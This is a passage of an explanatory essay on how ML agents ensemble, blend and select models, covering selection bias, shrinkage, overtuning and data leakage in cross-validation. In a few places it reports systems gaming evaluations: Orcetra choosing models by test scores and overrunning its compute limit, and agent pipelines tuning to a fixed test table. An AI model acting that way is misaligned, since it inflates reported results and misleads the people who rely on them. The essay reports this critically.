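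When people added or changed an ensemble member, the chance that the next version improved rose by 6.4 percentage points, and when they changed only the weights, it fell by 5.8. Neither kind of edit made a difference for Codex. The human results fit the variance formula, because a new member can lower the correlation between errors, while new weights can only redistribute existing errors.

The Codex comparison covers ten runs, but one of them supplied 1,017 of the 1,695 edits, so the 78% may largely describe that run. Four of the runs had fewer than ten edits. Codex's behaviour may also be partly explained by the agents' instructions to spend spare time on things like more folds, test-time augmentation and ensembling, although MLEvolve received the same instructions and ensembled far less.

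The human figures are associations. Across 127 competitions, people who spent a larger share of their edits on re-weighting tended to finish higher, with a correlation of about 0.32. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 5.8-point drop, because only someone who has already built an ensemble can re-weight it, and people probably adjust weights late, when further improvement is hard to find.

Yan and colleagues also gave Codex a planning prompt based on human practice, with instructions to use cross-validation from the start, try several model families and keep adding new ensemble members. Re-weighting fell about fivefold, and scores improved on five of the seven competitions and stayed within noise on the other two. But in a competition on chest X-rays, the AUC rose from 0.545, barely better than guessing, to 0.877. A gain that large must come mainly from getting a working model, so the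 experiment cannot isolate the value of better ensembling.

### A blend that paid

Other agents ensemble too little. In *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen coding agent made five attempts at each contest while a second agent periodically inspected its files and sent back a list of faults. Two of the most common faults, which appeared in 68% to 84% of attempts, were too little variety and ensembling, and repeating nearly identical experiments.

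One of their cases shows how much a different kind of member can add to an ensemble. Entrants had to tell icebergs from ships in small radar images. In the first three attempts, the coding agent used only summary statistics of each image, such as averages of the radar bands. The best of these models, built with CatBoost, had a cross-validated log loss of 0.303 and outranked 21.8% of human entrants on the private leaderboard. In the fourth attempt, after the supervising agent pointed out that nobody had trained a model on the images themselves, the coding agent trained a convolutional network on the raw pixels. The network alone was worse than CatBoost, with a log loss of 0.344.

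The supervising agent then used the saved out-of-fold predictions to calculate a blend's score. With a weight of 0.45 on CatBoost and 0.55 on the network, the log loss fell to 0.2407. Convexity guarantees only that the blend's loss is no higher than the weighted average of the two separate losses, which is about 0.326. The blend's loss was 26% lower than that average and 21% lower than the stronger model's. One model used summary statistics as input and the other used shapes, so they presumably made different mistakes. The coding agent submitted the blend, and its private percentile rose from 21.8 to 52.3, moving it past roughly a thousand of the 3,330 teams.

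The agent never submitted the network alone, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much of the rise came from blending. It also chose the blending weight on the same predictions that produced the 0.2407, though a single weight leaves little room for overfitting. The fifth attempt gives a stronger reason for caution about validation loss, because its loss was lower still, at 0.232, but it outranked only 3.7% of entrants.

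In a contest on used-car prices, the coding agent averaged the predictions of three boosted-tree models and submitted the blend without scoring it. The supervising agent estimated the blend's error at 75,876, worse than the 73,174 of the best single model, and the coding agent withdrew it. But the supervisor called its figure a naive linear estimate, which presumably means it averaged the three models' errors. The root-mean-square error of averaged predictions can't exceed that average, so the estimate was a worst case and the blend may have been fine. The coding agent later stacked two of the models using out-of-fold predictions and reached 72,590. Scoring the blend would have shown whether it beat the best single model, and this takes almost no compute when out-of-fold predictions have been saved.

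### Why tiny gains are worth chasing

The used-car contest also shows that rank can change a lot when accuracy barely changes. Between the third attempt and the final stack, the cross-validated error fell by only 0.8%, from 73,185 to 72,590, while the percentile on the private leaderboard rose from 43.6 to 80.5.

Medal thresholds can make the effect even more extreme. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0. Only the top 122 teams win a medal, so every medal requires a score of 1.0. A submission that scores 1.0 receives gold, while one that scores 0.99996 receives no medal, although it outranks 87.7% of the entrants.

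At an AUC of 0.99996, the model misorders about four pairs of photographs in 100,000. If averaging fixes those last few pairs, the agent goes from no medal to gold, but someone using the model to survey a desert would be unlikely to notice the difference.

Small gains can also be luck. In the Titanic contest, where entrants predict which passengers survived, Naik and colleagues' agent replaced its CatBoost predictions with a weighted vote that changed 26 of the 418 answers. Accuracy rose from 0.77033 to 0.77511, which is two more correct answers if all 418 counted towards the score. Since each change either fixed a mistake or created one, the vote fixed 14 and created 12. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, the vote would have done at least this well 42% of the time. Yet the agent's percentile on the public leaderboard rose from 32.8 to 52.4.

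Medal rates are therefore a crude measure of what an ensemble adds. Ko and colleagues examined 306 submissions from six search methods on 17 tasks and counted 31 gold medals. Seventeen of those medals came from the contest on detecting insults, which had only 50 teams, and twelve tasks produced no gold. On those twelve tasks, an improvement that fell short of gold would not change the gold rate.

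The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. One of the six methods merged the ideas in four candidate programs into a new program. It won gold in 5.9% of runs, against 11.8% for plain AIDE, but its average percentile was higher, at 47.2 against 36.9. MLE-STAR's four additional medals are similarly weak evidence of how much its predictions improved.

### The cost of each prediction

Suppose an agent trains six kinds of network, each once per fold in five-fold cross-validation, then runs every trained network on eight altered copies of each image and submits the average. It has to store 30 trained networks and make 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 predictions per image.

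If one prediction takes a hundredth of a second, a full answer from the ensemble takes 2.4 seconds of processor time. A clinic that examines a few dozen lesions a day could easily handle that. A website that checks ten million images a day would need about 28 processor-hours a day for a single model and about 6,700 for the ensemble, which would keep 278 processors running day and night. Splitting the work among processors shortens the wait for each answer but doesn't reduce the total processor time.

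MLE-bench limits the time for the whole run but doesn't penalise a submission that would take a lot of computation to use afterwards. An agent with three hours left therefore has an incentive to add more folds and altered copies, even for a gain in the fifth decimal place. If it instead refitted each of the six models once on all the data and skipped the altered copies, it would need only six predictions, a fortieth of the computation, but the leaderboard gives it no reason to measure how much accuracy that would lose.

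The best-known historical example is the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix offered $1 million for predicting film ratings with at least 10% less error than its own system. By 2007 the leading team had cut the error by 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms. Two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote in 2012 that the company had put only two of the algorithms into use. These two algorithms had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 when blended. The blend's error was about 7.5% below the original system's, which was most of the improvement from all 107.

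The winning entry in 2009 combined hundreds of models and passed the 10% mark, but Netflix never deployed it. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The company was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming, which changed what it needed from recommendations. Netflix did deploy the blend of two, so the Netflix Prize is evidence against very large blends more than against blending itself.

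### One larger model at the same cost

Comparing an ensemble of ten models with one of its members shows that averaging helps, but not that it was the best use of the computation. It is fairer to compare the ensemble with a single model given the same total computation.

A fair test of ensembling should match both the computation spent on finding a solution and the computation spent on each prediction. In the MLE-STAR experiment, picking the better of two solutions takes about as much search as averaging them, so the fair comparison for search is 28 medals for picking against 29 for averaging. Refining one solution for twice as long would be another useful control, but Nam and colleagues did not include it. Averaging two solutions roughly doubles the computation per prediction compared with picking one, and in this experiment it earned one more medal in 66 runs, a difference well within the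 noise.

Unlike averaging, a larger network can also reduce bias, by learning patterns that every small one misses. But each increase in size helps less, and beyond some point two medium networks can be more efficient. In *Wisdom of Committees*, Xiaofang Wang and colleagues found that two EfficientNet-B5 image networks together matched the accuracy of one much larger EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, with about half the arithmetic per image. When compute was more limited, a single network did better. Abe and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger single network can reproduce many of the benefits that people credit to ensembles, including better estimates of uncertainty.

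These results come from standard image collections, where researchers had already worked out how to train networks of every size. But an agent with one graphics processor and 24 hours may find that a large network doesn't fit in memory or finish training in time. It can instead train five small networks one after another, and if the fifth crashes, it still has the other four to submit. Of the 497,056 agent-written programs that Ko and colleagues used as training data, 52% crashed and 7% ran out of time or stopped early. Ensembling can therefore be a sensible choice for an agent even when a skilled engineer with more time would prefer one large model.

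### Distillation

Distillation keeps some of the ensemble's gain without running every model for each prediction. The ensemble first predicts probabilities for a large set of inputs, which need no labels. A single network, called the student, then trains to reproduce those probabilities. They carry more information than labels because a 70% chance that an image shows a ship also indicates that the image is hard to classify. After training, users run only the student.

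Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed training a single model to imitate an ensemble in *Model Compression* (2006), partly to make the huge ensembles from greedy selection practical. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested a similar method on speech recognition in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A single network trained normally classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and an average of ten networks reached 61.1%. A single network of the same size trained to imitate the ensemble reached 60.8%, keeping 86% of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation to run.

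Distillation can turn the gain from averaging into an improvement in a single model, the student. It cannot remove mistakes that all the ensemble's members share, because the student learns to copy those mistakes. It also doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because the whole ensemble has to be trained before the student.

The student also needs suitable inputs. If the ensemble's members have memorised their training rows, their predicted probabilities on those rows will be close to 0 or 1 and will give the student little information beyond the labels. Out-of-fold predictions or fresh unlabelled data avoid this problem, but an agent working with a few hundred examples may have little fresh data, and many contests forbid training on the test inputs.

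An agent that seeks only a higher rank has no reason to take this last step, because the student will usually score slightly below the ensemble. In the cactus contest, even a tiny drop in score would lose the medal. A user who wants a distilled model from such an agent would have to ask for one or limit the computation that each prediction may use.

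## How does picking the best of many solutions inflate a score?

Unlike the gain from averaging, selection bias can raise the best validation score even when no solution predicts better than the others, because a search tends to pick the one that was luckiest on the validation rows.

On MLE-bench, this bias inflates the validation score that guides the agent. It doesn't inflate the medal rate, because the agent never sees the test scores. Researchers would inflate the medal rate too if they ran an agent several times and reported only the run with the best test score.

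### A hundred equally good candidates

Suppose an agent has 2,000 validation rows and a model that classifies 85% of new cases correctly. The validation score will rarely be exactly 85%, because a random sample of rows contains slightly more or fewer hard cases than usual. The standard error, which is the typical size of this deviation, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. A single model's score is about as likely to be too high as too low, so it is right on average.

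Suppose the agent has 100 such models, all with a true accuracy of 85%, and reports the highest score. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. The agent therefore reports about 87%, which is 2 points too high.

| Equally good candidates | Average height of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if score errors are independent | Excess if score errors correlate at 0.9 |
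|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

The last column is usually more realistic. All the candidates are scored on the same validation rows, so an unusually hard set of rows lowers all their scores together. If each score has standard error σ and the errors have correlation ρ, each error has a shared part with variance ρσ² and an independent part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero over many validation sets. Only the independent parts produce selection bias, and their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ).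 With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 0.25 points, and the best of 100 candidates looks 0.6 points better than it is.

If two models are each 85% accurate and have a correlation of 0.9, exactly one of them is right on about 2.5% of the rows. Two versions of the same script could easily agree that closely, but two unrelated kinds of model probably would not. The variety that makes an ensemble useful therefore also increases how much noise can inflate the score of the best model picked.

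Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in Orcetra, their own program for automated model search. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result. A standard approximation, σ√(2 ln *K*) for *K* candidates, gave an inflation of about 1.30 accuracy points. The measured bias was only 0.27 points, and Zhang and Zhao attribute the gap to the candidates sharing the same test rows. Part of the gap also comes from the approximation itself, which for 40 candidates puts the best score 2.72 standard errors above the true score, while the exact average is 2.16.

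Even a small bias can decide close contests. Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals had been 0.10 points. It won on 37.5% of 104 datasets when it chose models by their test scores, and on 32.7% when it chose them the same way using separate validation data. Orcetra's win rate had fallen much further, from 59% to 34%, when its creators corrected the whole comparison, but most of that drop came from correcting for computing time that Orcetra had used beyond its limit.

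Selection bias also shrinks when the candidates differ in true quality, because a model that is far better than the rest will win with or without luck. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move further apart.

### How much of a lead to believe

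When candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let τ² be the variance of the candidates' true accuracies, and from here on let σ² be the variance of the noise specific to each candidate's score. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average candidate is:

believed lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences.

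In the example with correlated errors, σ is 0.25 points. The agent can't observe τ directly, but it can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores. Suppose the 100 scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, or a variance of about 0.12. Noise accounts for about 0.06 of that variance, so the fraction of a lead that is likely to be real is about 0.48. A winner that leads the average by 0.9 points is therefore probably only about 0.43 points better. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1 point, about 94% of the lead would probably be real, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, only about 14% would be.

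If all the candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the top scorer is still the best choice. The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the average candidate is 85% accurate and τ is 0.5 points. Model A scores 87% on 400 rows, and model B scores 86% on a separate 2,000 rows. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for A and 0.8 for B. Shrinkage therefore reduces A's lead over the average from 2 points to 0.15, and B's from 1 point to 0.28, so the agent should choose B despite its lower score.

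In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested this formula on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers also scored every version on 600 held-out questions. When they picked the best of the four using only 16 questions, its true advantage over the other versions was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. The loop could estimate the right amount of shrinkage from its own records. After shrinking, the average advantage was within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points without shrinking. But the estimate from any single run was imprecise, and the bell-curve version tended to shrink scores too little when a few rewrites were disastrous.

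### When a search keeps every apparent improvement

Agents such as AIDE build on any change that raises the validation score, which can lead them to accept harmful changes.

If each script's score has independent noise of 0.25 points, the difference between two scores has noise of about 0.36 points. A change that truly lowers accuracy by 0.36 points would still appear to help about 16% of the time on fresh validation rows, and the measured gain in those cases would average about 0.19 points. The agent would then log a small improvement even though the model had become worse. An agent that tries mostly bad ideas will accumulate many such entries.

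Agents usually reuse the same rows, so a script that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score in every later comparison, and a new script has to beat that score. This can block real improvements as well as harmful changes. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. With 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while their model for fresh questions implied 9.7. The smaller overstatement fits lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause.

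The errors can still add up over a run. In a pre-registered experiment, these loops' final scores exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger gaps are a poor guide to a typical competition entry, because these loops edited written instructions and machine-learning agents often have thousands of validation rows.

### Blend weights fit noise too

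Choosing weights for a blend is also a form of selection, because each set of weights is a different candidate. There are infinitely many sets, but most give nearly the same predictions, so the number of weights is a better guide to the bias than the number of possible blends.

Suppose an agent fits *p* free weights on *n* rows by minimising log loss. There is some ideal set of weights that would give the lowest loss on an unlimited supply of new cases. The fitted weights do better than the ideal ones on the fitted rows, by about *p*/(2*n*) on average, because they suit those rows' peculiarities. On fresh rows they do worse than the ideal ones, also by about *p*/(2*n*), because those peculiarities are absent. The gap between fitted and fresh rows is therefore:

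expected gap in log loss ≈ *p*/(2*n*) + *p*/(2*n*) = *p*/*n*

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike used this reasoning in the 1970s to derive his criterion for comparing models. The reasoning assumes independent rows, many more rows than weights, and a blend that can describe the true probabilities reasonably well. Requiring the weights to be positive and sum to one usually narrows the gap.

With 20 weights and 1,000 rows, the gap is about 0.02. Half of it is inflation in the reported score, and the other half is an actual loss of performance from imperfect weights. An agent whose blend beats a plain average by 0.015 on the fitted rows may therefore have gained nothing. One weight on 1,000 rows gives a gap of 0.001, so overfitting can explain very little of the iceberg blend's 0.06 advantage over CatBoost. With 100,000 rows, even 150 free weights would give a gap of 0.0015.

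The formula covers only the weights, so it misses any bias from choosing the members. Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally good models, each with its own noise of 0.25 points, and keeps the 20 with the best out-of-fold scores. On average, those 20 will look about 0.6 points better than they are, before the agent fits any weights. If it then fits the weights on the same out-of-fold predictions, it will tend to give the most weight to the luckiest models.

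Greedy ensemble selection repeats this at every step. Adding 20 members from a library of 1,000 takes 20,000 comparisons on the same rows, and each addition can exploit chance errors that the earlier ones left. *GeNeX* (2026) argues that this bias compounds as the ensemble grows and the search widens. An agent adds further bias if it then uses the same predictions to pick the best of several blends and tune a decision threshold.

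### Climbing a leaderboard with random labels

In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrate an extreme case, in which blending raises a public score without any learning. Their imaginary contest has 12,000 test rows with yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of them public and 8,000 private. The contestant never looks at the data. A slightly stronger version of their method works as follows:

1. Generate 400 random lists of 12,000 labels, as if by tossing coins.
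2. Submit each list and note its public score.
3. Flip every label in any list that scored below 50%.
4. For each row, submit the majority vote of the 400 lists.

A random list's public score has a standard error of 0.79 points. After the flips, every list scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.6%. On a typical public row, about 202.5 of the 400 lists now have the right label, with a standard deviation of 10 from row to row. The majority is right when more than 200 lists are right. Because 200 is only a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, this happens about 60% of the time.

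The majority vote therefore scores about 60% on the public leaderboard. It scores about 50% on the private rows, because the public scores contain no information about the private labels. This version flips the low-scoring lists. Blum and Hardt discarded them instead, which by the same arithmetic gives a public score of about 57%.

Blending inflates the score far more than picking a single winner. The best of the 400 random lists would score only a little over 52%. Each score contains a little information about all 4,000 public labels, and the majority vote combines this information across lists. For *k* lists and *n* public rows, the inflation grows roughly as √((ln *k*) / *n*) for the best single list and as √(*k* / *n*) for the blend. With 1,600 lists, the blend would reach about 69%.

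A Kaggle contestant limited to five submissions a day would need 80 days to score 400 lists, but an ML agent can calculate as many validation scores as its time allows. The agent would have no reason to submit coin tosses, but it could produce a similar effect by accident if it trained hundreds of nearly useless models and selected or weighted them by their validation scores.

Most searches have much less room to fit noise than this. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard theorem that limits the gap by the number of different solutions to which the scores could have led. If there are *M* possible solutions, all fixed before anyone sees the scores, then with probability 1 − δ the gap for every one of them is at most:

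√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

The random blend allows 2⁴⁰⁰ results, because each list is either flipped or left alone. With 4,000 rows and 95% confidence, the limit on the gap is 19 points, so a 10-point gap is well within it. If the scores were used only to choose among 1,000 ready-made models, the limit would be 3.6 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful machine-learning strategies overfit little because they can be described in a few words. A long list of blend weights fitted to many decimal places is harder to describe briefly.

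### Cross-validation and reused folds

Cross-validation reduces selection bias by making each score less noisy. An agent that holds out a fifth of 2,000 labelled rows scores each candidate on only 400, so the standard error at 85% accuracy is 1.8 points. Five-fold cross-validation scores each candidate on all 2,000 rows, which lowers the standard error to roughly 0.8 points. The best of 100 independent, equally good candidates would then score about 2 points too high, compared with 4.5 points under the single split.

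The remaining 2 points come from choosing the winner and scoring it on the same rows. Although the predictions are out-of-fold, the agent still used those rows' labels to compare the 100 candidates. Rerunning the winning script's cross-validation on the same folds would reproduce the lucky score.

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating the choice inside each fold:

1. Split the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
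2. Run the entire search on the other four, using ordinary cross-validation within them to choose models, settings and blend weights.
3. Score the winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four parts and average the five scores.

The agent doesn't use an outer part to choose the solution that is scored on it. The average score measures the search procedure, not any one model, and tends to be slightly pessimistic because each search uses only 80% of the data. To get a final model, the agent has to search once more on all the rows. That makes six searches, or six days of computation if each takes 24 hours. The bias also returns if someone runs several search procedures and reports the best nested score.

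Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of nesting. They used a simple classifier with only two settings to tune, on 13 small and medium-sized datasets. In one procedure, they tuned the settings once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they tuned the settings afresh within each fold.

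The first procedure gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. On a breast-cancer dataset, the estimated error was 26.3% with tuning outside the folds and 27.5% with tuning inside them. On a thyroid dataset, the estimates were 3.7% and 4.3%. Most of the other differences were below a quarter of a percentage point. These effects are sizeable for just two settings, since the differences between competing classifiers on the same datasets were often no larger.

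### When the search picks a worse model

A winner with an inflated score may still be the best candidate available, but noise can also move the search from a good solution to a worse one. Cawley and Talbot found this when they gave their classifier a separate sensitivity setting for each input feature. The more flexible version included the simpler one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it would have done at least as well. On a heart-disease dataset, the extra settings improved the cross-validation criterion from 42.6 to 37.0, where lower is better, but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

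Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this kind of loss overtuning. They studied searches over hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. The incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. It differs from the generalisation gap, the difference between validation and test error, which they call meta-overfitting. If every configuration's validation error is 3 points too low, there is a gap but no overtuning, because the configurations are still ranked correctly.

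To compare different tasks, they calculate relative overtuning, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later incumbent reaches 15%, and the final one has 16%. The search has lost 1 of the 5 points it had gained, so relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final error were 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the first configuration would have been the better submission.

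Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that included validation and test results. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had a value above 1, meaning the search ended with a worse model than it started with. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in over half their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

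These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by at least 0.001, because the relative measure is unstable when the improvement is close to zero. Some of those runs may have started with their best configuration and then moved to a worse one, so the 10% figure could understate how often tuning does harm.

To examine the causes more closely, Schneider and colleagues used one collection of 14,400 runs. It covered every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four validation methods, with ten repeats on each of ten datasets. Each run tried 500 random configurations, and the test scores came from a separate set of 5,000 rows.

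Using 5,000 rows instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by about 47%. Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about 38% compared with a single split. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off. CatBoost had about five times the odds of a simple linear model, probably because its greater flexibility gave the search more ways to fit noise.

For CatBoost with 500 rows, the statistical model fitted to these runs implies a gap between validation and test accuracy of about 5.1 points with a single split, 3.1 with five-fold cross-validation and 2.3 with five repeats. Cross-validation narrowed the gap considerably, but a sizeable one remained after 500 trials.

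A search can inflate its best score more and still choose a better configuration. In one experiment, some runs drew a new random split for every configuration. With a single split per configuration and AUC as the metric, this widened the gap between validation and test scores by about 0.055, yet the chosen configurations performed better on the test data. The wider gap makes sense because configurations scored on different splits don't share the same luck, so the best score can be further from the true performance. The choices probably improved because the search no longer favoured configurations that suited one particular split.

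Selection bias often barely changes the ranking of models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes an experiment in which every hyperparameter was tuned directly on the test data. This inflated the scores significantly on every benchmark, but the effect was mild compared with the variation between random data splits. When all the models had this advantage, their order barely changed. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting to public leaderboards in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. A ranking is less trustworthy when some competitors can choose from more test scores than others, as when Orcetra picked the best of dozens and its rivals each had only one.

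## How does information leak through folds, stacking and augmentation?

Leakage can inflate the score of a single model, whereas selection bias arises from choosing among many candidates. In cross-validation, a leak occurs when a validation row, or something computed from its label, influences the model that predicts that row. A larger validation set reduces the noise in the inflated score but does not remove the bias.

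Like selection bias, a leak between an agent's own folds doesn't inflate its medal rate on MLE-bench. It can lower the rate, because the agent may submit the script with the worst leak instead of the one with the best predictions.

### Preprocessing before the split

Cross-validation is sound only if every step that learns from data is repeated inside each fold. Suppose an agent subtracts the average income of all 1,000 customers from each customer's income before making five folds. Each validation customer has contributed a thousandth of that average. This is technically a leak, but its effect on the score is usually too small to measure. The same goes for imputation, which fills gaps in a column, for instance with its median.

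Two experiments compared faulty and correct versions of the same procedure. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made 600 such comparisons on eight small datasets with three kinds of model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used up to 2,047 datasets. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points of 0.01.

| Fault | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling fitted on all rows | −0.01 | 0.0 |
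| Gaps filled with the median of all rows | −0.11 | – |
| Target encoding fitted on all rows | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Columns chosen using all the labels | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| Copies of evaluation rows in the training data | +1.5 | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Early stopping on the rows that give the reported score | – | +0.8 |
| Random folds on time-ordered data | – | +2.3 |

Roth's figure for choosing columns is based on only 49 datasets with many columns for their size, and the figure for time-ordered data on only 14 datasets. Results for individual datasets also vary widely around the averages. In Sharma's experiment, target encoding added 9.8 points on a survey about extramarital affairs and almost nothing on a wine dataset where the models were already nearly perfect.

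Faults that involve labels or copied rows matter more than faults in scaling. However, both experiments used ordinary tabular data, and Sharma cites earlier work in which preprocessing without labels biased cross-validation in either direction.

Agents can also take statistics from the competition's test inputs. For example, an agent might join the training and test tables and fill missing ages with the median across both. The validation score barely changes, but the test score may improve because the preprocessing suits those particular test rows. That improvement may not carry over to real use, where the model has to judge one new customer at a time and has no test table to draw on. *SemPipes* (2026) describes several agent-written pipelines that join the two tables, and notes that the habit is common in Kaggle code, where people want to do well on one fixed test set.

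### A useless column that looks useful

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the rows in that category. Suppose 1,000 customers live in 500 postcodes, two in each. Half of the customers cancel their subscriptions, and postcode is unrelated to who cancels. An agent computes the average for each postcode from all 1,000 rows before splitting them into folds.

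If a customer cancelled, their label is 1. The other customer in the postcode is equally likely to have a label of 0 or 1, so the encoding is either 0.5 or 1. For a customer who stayed, it is either 0 or 0.5. A customer who cancelled therefore never has a lower encoding than one who stayed. The two tie only if both have 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. AUC counts a tie as half, so:

AUC = 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875

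This column's true AUC on new customers is 0.5, the same as guessing. The training rows contain their own labels in the same way, so the model learns to rely on the column, and its score on the validation rows makes this reliance look justified.

In a larger category, each row's own label has less weight in the average. Sharma tested this by adding a random category to each dataset and varying the number of rows per category. The middle column below extends the calculation above, and the last column gives Sharma's results for logistic regression.

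| Rows per category | Calculated AUC of the useless column alone | Measured rise in the whole model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | 5.87 points |
| 5 | 0.746 | 2.87 points |
| 10 | 0.676 | 1.24 points |
| 20 | 0.625 | 0.84 points |
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.61 points |

The measured rises are much smaller because Sharma's models also had useful columns, and some of the models already had close to a perfect score. Sharma also smoothed the encodings, which pulls the averages for small categories towards the overall average.

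To avoid the leak, the agent should compute the encodings from only the training rows of each fold and leave each training row's own label out of that row's encoding. If it does only the first, the model still learns to rely on the useless column, but the validation rows' encodings no longer include their own labels. The validation score then tends to fall, which gives the agent a chance to notice the mistake.

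### Related rows in different folds

Suppose a hospital has four photographs of each patient's lesion, and an agent assigns photographs to folds at random. For nearly every validation photograph, the training data then contains another photograph of the same lesion, and the network can score well by recognising the patient. The validation score falls when the agent keeps all of a patient's photographs in one fold. The same problem arises with several purchases by one user or with near-identical news articles. If the organiser also split the test set by photograph, the test score is inflated too, and comparing the validation and test scores won't reveal the leak.

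The size of the effect depends on how many validation rows have companions in the training data and how well the model memorises them. If a fifth of the validation rows have a copy in training, and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the others, its validation accuracy will be 84%. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training data, AUC rose by 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth similarly found the largest effects in decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which fit individual rows closely. An agent comparing models on such data would therefore favour those that memorise best.

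Augmenting the data before splitting it causes the same problem. If an agent makes four altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs and then divides the 5,000 images into five random folds, only about one validation image in 625 will have all four other versions of its photograph in its own fold. The rest will have at least one version in the training data. As the agent adds copies, the validation score may keep rising towards perfection while the test score does not. Test-time augmentation doesn't cause this leak, because the altered copies of a validation photograph go only to a model that has never trained on that photograph.

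Oversampling before the split is a common version of this mistake in tabular data. Oversampling adds rows to a rare class until the classes are balanced, either by copying existing rows or, in a method called SMOTE, by creating new rows between neighbouring ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recounts how Vandewiele and colleagues showed, on a dataset about births, that using SMOTE before the split puts near neighbours on both sides of it. Roth found that SMOTE inflated scores about as much as plain copying. Oversampling raised AUC by 24.7 points on samples of 50 rows and by 6.9 points on samples of 2,000, far more than any fault in the first table.

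Rows can also be related through time. Suppose a shop wants to forecast next month's sales from three years of daily records. With random folds, the model may predict a Tuesday after training on the Monday and Wednesday around it, but it won't have surrounding days to train on when it forecasts next month. A score that drops when each fold trains on the past and validates on a later period is a sign of this leak. Roth's average drop of 2.3 points comes from datasets with real timestamps, and the effect was close to zero where nothing changed over time.

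### Early stopping and stacking

Early stopping ends training when a network's score on held-out data stops improving. Suppose an agent scores the held-out fold after each of 50 passes through the training data, keeps the network from the best pass and reports its score on that same fold. This is small-scale selection bias, because the agent reports the highest score among 50 versions of one network. Averaging over five folds doesn't remove the bias, since each fold's score is selected in the same way. Roth measured a modest rise of 0.8 points, with some inflation in 76% of datasets. An agent can avoid this bias by using a separate slice of the training data to decide when to stop.

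Stacking leaks information when the second-level model trains on in-sample predictions, which are the base models' predictions for rows they trained on. Suppose a random forest gets 100% of its training rows right but only 80% of new ones, while a linear model gets 82% of both. The forest's in-sample predictions are perfect, so the second-level model learns to copy them. The stack then scores 100% on the rows used to fit it but 80% on new rows, which is worse than the linear model alone.

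Out-of-fold predictions fix the leak that in-sample predictions cause, but an indirect leak remains. If an agent trains the stacker on four folds and scores it on the fifth, some of the stacker's inputs come from base models that trained on the fifth fold. Roth predicted that out-of-fold stacking would inflate scores for a similar reason, but the measured scores were slightly too low. The indirect leak therefore seems minor compared with the one from in-sample predictions.

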